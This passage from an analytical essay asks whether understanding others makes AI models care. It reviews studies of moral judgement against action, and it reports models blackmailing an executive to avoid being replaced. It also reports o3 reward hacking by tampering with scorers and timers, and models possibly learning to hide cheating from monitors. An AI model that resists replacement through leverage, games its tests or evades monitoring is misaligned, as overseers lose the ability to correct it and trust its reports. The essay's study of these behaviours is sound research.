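There is older evidence that models can play whatever part a prompt describes. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of altruistic, cooperative, competitive and selfish behaviour, then had it play the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide some money with another. Its choices matched the descriptions of altruism and selfishness to some extent. Nobody would conclude that a model had come to see the value of selfishness because it acted more selfishly when a prompt described selfishness, and its response to a prompt about compassion needs no deeper explanation.

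A prompt can also give a model a fact and leave it to decide what to do. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can make language models cooperate. This is closer to a test of understanding, but a fact about similarity can matter even to a selfish player. Suppose the model thinks there is a probability $p$ that its opponent will make the same choice as it does. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the opponent's, its expected payoffs are:

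$$\text{cooperate: } 3p \qquad\qquad \text{betray: } p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p$$

Cooperating is better when $p$ is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This reasoning fails under causal decision theory, because the model's choice does not cause the opponent's. But a model that follows the reasoning could cooperate with a near-copy of itself without caring about the copy. Cooperation in response to information is evidence of intrinsic care only if the information gives the model no selfish reason to cooperate.

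*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) reports a test in which models did have something to lose by cooperating. Language models played repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. The researchers gave the games an explicit moral context and varied the threat to the model's survival and the behaviour of the other players. The models often failed to do what the moral context called for, particularly when doing so would leave them worse off.

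By contrast, Laukkonen and colleagues' prompts had a large effect. A moral context lets a model identify what it ought to do, while the care prompt is an instruction to do it. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and situations, but it suggests that the prompts' effect came more from the instruction than from the insight.

### Judging an act wrong and doing it anyway

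Psychologists have studied the gap between people's moral judgements and their actions for decades, and AI researchers have begun to measure it in models. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) presents a model with dilemmas about whether to report someone, then asks whether reporting is right, what people would do, and whether the model itself would report. However, a model's answer about what it would do is not an observation of what it does, and it may be as unreliable as the ethics professors' reports of their own kindness would be if no one had checked their behaviour.

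*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares models' judgements with their actions. A model first judges a scenario as an outside observer, then acts as the agent in a matching one. If it takes the action it judged wrong, it has contradicted its own standard, so the researchers don't need to decide whether that standard is correct. The paper cites similar gaps elsewhere, such as models answering questions about privacy better than they respect privacy when they act as agents.

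Some of these contradictions could be noise. Suppose a model judges an act wrong 90 per cent of the time and declines to do it 90 per cent of the time. If the two answers vary independently, they will disagree in 18 per cent of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the model acts as well as it judges. Evidence of a gap between judgement and action is convincing only if the model does the act more often than it judges the act acceptable.

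*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the gap between models' moral judgement and their behaviour widens sharply when they act as autonomous agents. Models that do well on tests of moral judgement can act destructively when their goals conflict or when they are under social pressure. In the best-known tests of this kind, reported in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the emails reveal that the company plans to replace the model and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then attempted it anyway.

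The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, and a model might have treated the affair as a cue to continue a familiar kind of story. But the evidence suggests that models did not behave badly only because they suspected a test. When Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only about 7 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

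More recent models have behaved better in these scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail scenario and another in which the model could send confidential files to a competitor. Every model clearly refused to send the files. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the models also refused to blackmail anyone. The paper's own method makes models narrate an act's consequences and its effects on everyone concerned. With this method, the blackmail results were less clear, because the models wrote so much about the people affected that they often ran out of space before reaching a decision. The paper interprets these answers as unfinished refusals, which seems reasonable, but they are not evidence that thinking about those people made the models behave better.

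The replication was also very small, with about three runs for each combination. A model that blackmailed the executive 96 per cent of the time would almost certainly have done so at least once in three runs, but one that did it 30 per cent of the time would have a 34 per cent chance of never doing it ($0.7^3 \approx 0.34$). And the scenarios had been public for a year, so developers could have trained their models to refuse in situations like these.

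### Cheating on tests

The clearest evidence that a model knew it was doing something unwanted comes from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, which tests what AI systems can do, gave OpenAI's o3 programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring, and found that the model sometimes cheated by attacking the scoring program instead of doing the task. In one case, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Its program found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and tampered with the timer so that it seemed to finish almost instantly.

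METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 said no every time. Older cases of cheating were easier to attribute to ignorance. A program that learned to play a boat-racing game, for example, had no concept of a race or of what its designers wanted. But o3 cheated even though it could describe what users wanted and say that it would never cheat.

Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. People who took METR's tasks also had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way, though people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. They probably understood the user's wishes no better than o3 did, so understanding is unlikely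 to explain the difference.

There are reasons to be careful with this result:

- On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating did fit the user's intention.
- METR put the question after o3 had produced its plan, so o3 may not have considered the user's intention while it was planning.
- o3 may have seen the tasks as a game in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge.
- METR thought its story about real research was contrived enough for o3 to see through.

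OpenAI let METR look at a small sample of o3's private reasoning, which helps with the second point. The reasoning in the flagged runs closely resembled the explanations o3 gave openly, so o3 was cheating deliberately. This does not show that it was thinking about the user's objections at the time.

*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, a small follow-up by a student on an AI safety course, gives some support to the idea that o3 misread its situation. On one task, o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer instructions did not help, and o3 showed signs of knowing that it was in a test. But when an added instruction told it more about the situation, it cheated in only three of ten runs. So what a model believes about its circumstances can affect its behavior more than a rule against cheating. Understanding did affect o3's conduct here, but o3 already had some tendency to do honest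 work in the right kind of situation, and the new instruction probably brought that out.

METR attributes the cheating to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever gets a high score, including cheating. METR's tasks resemble exercises for training models to score well more than exercises for training them to follow a user's wishes. On this account, o3's knowledge of what users want had little influence because a different part of its training governed its behaviour on such tasks. A reservoir's operator with the same fault might describe the villagers' needs very well and still tamper with the cistern gauge that its engineers use to grade it.

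### Making a model represent others as it represents itself

Prompts leave a model's internal workings as they were. Carauleanu and colleagues tried to change how a model represents other people in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024). They gave models pairs of sentences that were nearly the same, except that one was about the model and the other about someone else. Then they fine-tuned the models to make their internal activity on the two sentences more alike. If $a_i$ is the activity of one internal unit, the training reduces this average over $n$ units:

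$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

In the main test, a burglar asks the model which of two rooms contains the more valuable object. Carauleanu and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it sent him to the room with the less valuable one. Fine-tuning reduced deceptive answers from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent in a seven-billion-parameter version of Mistral, and from 100 to 9.3 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The training did not directly reward honest answers, so this is an unusually clear case of a change in a model's representations changing what it does.

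But the change may not have made the model care more. A model asked where it would look for something valuable will name the room that contains it. If it then treats "Where should Bob look?" as much the same question, it will give the same answer. It becomes honest with Bob because it no longer separates his aims from its own, even though Bob is a burglar and many people would think it should have misled him. The test measures honesty, so a model could pass it without caring what happens to Bob or to the owner of the house.

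This resembles Sutskever's account of empathy and the connected cells in Doctor and colleagues' example. In all three cases, the agent only extends to the other being the attitude it has towards itself, so an operator indifferent to its own survival would also be indifferent to the villagers' survival.

Carauleanu and colleagues had to train for overlap between self and other. This training is not a way of improving a world model, since accurate prediction sometimes requires a sharp distinction between the two. Someone who expects prediction to lead to care would have to show that prediction alone produces the overlap.

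### Whether more capable models behave better

*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models from 2024 and 2025 in four situations that gave them a chance to cheat or to resist being shut down, and newer models did not consistently behave better than older ones. We might expect steady improvement if understanding made AI systems behave better. OpenAI's o3 cheated far more than the others, often after instructions not to, and o1-preview, which came out seven months earlier, was second. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated more than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the later Claude Opus 4 cheated less. Small changes of wording changed the results considerably, so the exact ranking may not mean much.

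METR also had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, though it had not measured this. It noticed similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1. However, recent models behaved better in the blackmail scenario, which suggests the opposite trend.

Raw rates of bad behaviour can mislead in both directions, because a model cannot exploit a flaw it fails to notice. Suppose an older model notices a flaw in the scorer in 10 per cent of tasks and exploits it in 30 per cent of those cases, so it cheats in 3 per cent of all tasks. A newer model notices a flaw in 60 per cent of tasks but exploits it in only 20 per cent of those cases, so it cheats in 12 per cent of all tasks. The newer model cheats four times as often, even though it exploits a smaller share of the flaws it notices. METR found a similar difference between its own sets of tasks. On one set of mostly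 software tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs, but on a set of AI research tasks it cheated in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent). METR suggests that this may be partly because the model could see the whole scoring function in the second set.

A falling rate of cheating can be misleading too. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. More capable models are better at this and at recognising tests. METR warns that if obvious cheating disappeared, researchers would have to look harder for the subtle kind. A developer's scores for successive models could therefore improve because the models care more, because they hide more of their cheating, or because they have learned what testers look for.

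### Separating knowledge from value training

Even with perfect measurements, comparisons between models would not show what causes good conduct. Developers usually improve a model's knowledge and its training in values at the same time. Let $K$ be how much a model understands about the beings it affects, $V$ how much value training it has had, and $C$ how well it treats them. The simplest way to write their relation is:

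$$C = a + bK + cV + dKV$$

$b$ is the effect of understanding alone, $c$ is the effect of value training alone, and $d$ is the additional effect of having both. Suppose $K$ and $V$ both rise by one unit with every generation, and conduct improves by ten points each time. If $d$ is zero, understanding could have contributed all ten points, value training could have contributed all ten, or each could have contributed five. Data from more generations can't distinguish these possibilities as long as $K$ and $V$ rise together.

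Some experiments vary value training while leaving knowledge almost unchanged. In research on emergent misalignment, a little training on bad advice made GPT-4o malicious without removing what it knew about harm. *Principled Under Pressure* likewise concludes that post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, determines whether the model acts on its own moral judgement. These findings suggest that $c$ or $d$ is large, but they don't show whether $b$ is zero, which the argument from prediction to care depends on.

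To find out, researchers would have to vary knowledge and hold value training fixed. They could start with copies of one model and train them to control a simulated reservoir. Two copies would learn a great deal about the villagers, including how thirst affects them, who is most at risk and what they fear. The other two would get the same amount of material about something irrelevant, such as the geology of the valley. One copy from each pair would then receive identical value training. The two main views would predict different results:

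| Copy of the model | If understanding brings care | If understanding only directs care |
|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge, no value training | Ignores the village | Ignores the village |
| Detailed knowledge, no value training | Protects the village | Ignores the village |
| Little knowledge, value training | Tries to help but makes mistakes | Tries to help but makes mistakes |
| Detailed knowledge, value training | Protects the village well | Protects the village well |

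Only the second copy distinguishes the two views. Both predict good conduct from the fourth copy, so observing it would not favor either view. Nearly every model in public use resembles the fourth copy.

For the test to work, protecting the village would have to require the operator to give up something it wants. The operator should need nothing from the villagers, or it might help them just to get it. It should also be unable to tell that it is being tested. Researchers would have to measure how well it understood the villagers before anyone looked at its conduct, so that nobody could later blame a bad result on shallow understanding.

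The hardest part would be finding a model without value training. A model trained on a large amount of human writing has learned to continue the many condemnations of cruelty in it. Researchers could remove moral language from the material about the villagers, leaving only medical records, diaries of daily routines and measurements of water use. But the model they started with would still have learned to predict ordinary text, including its moral language. To avoid this, they would have to train a smaller model from scratch on filtered text, and it might then understand too little about people for the test to be fair.

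A cheaper experiment would use an existing model and separate the parts of Laukkonen and colleagues' prompts. Some runs would include only facts about who depends on the operator and how, some only an instruction to be compassionate, some both, and some neither. If the facts alone made the model release more water even when doing so left it worse off, the result would show that information about dependence can change its conduct without any request to behave differently. Since the model would already have been through value training, it would be in much the same position as the students who bought less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it.
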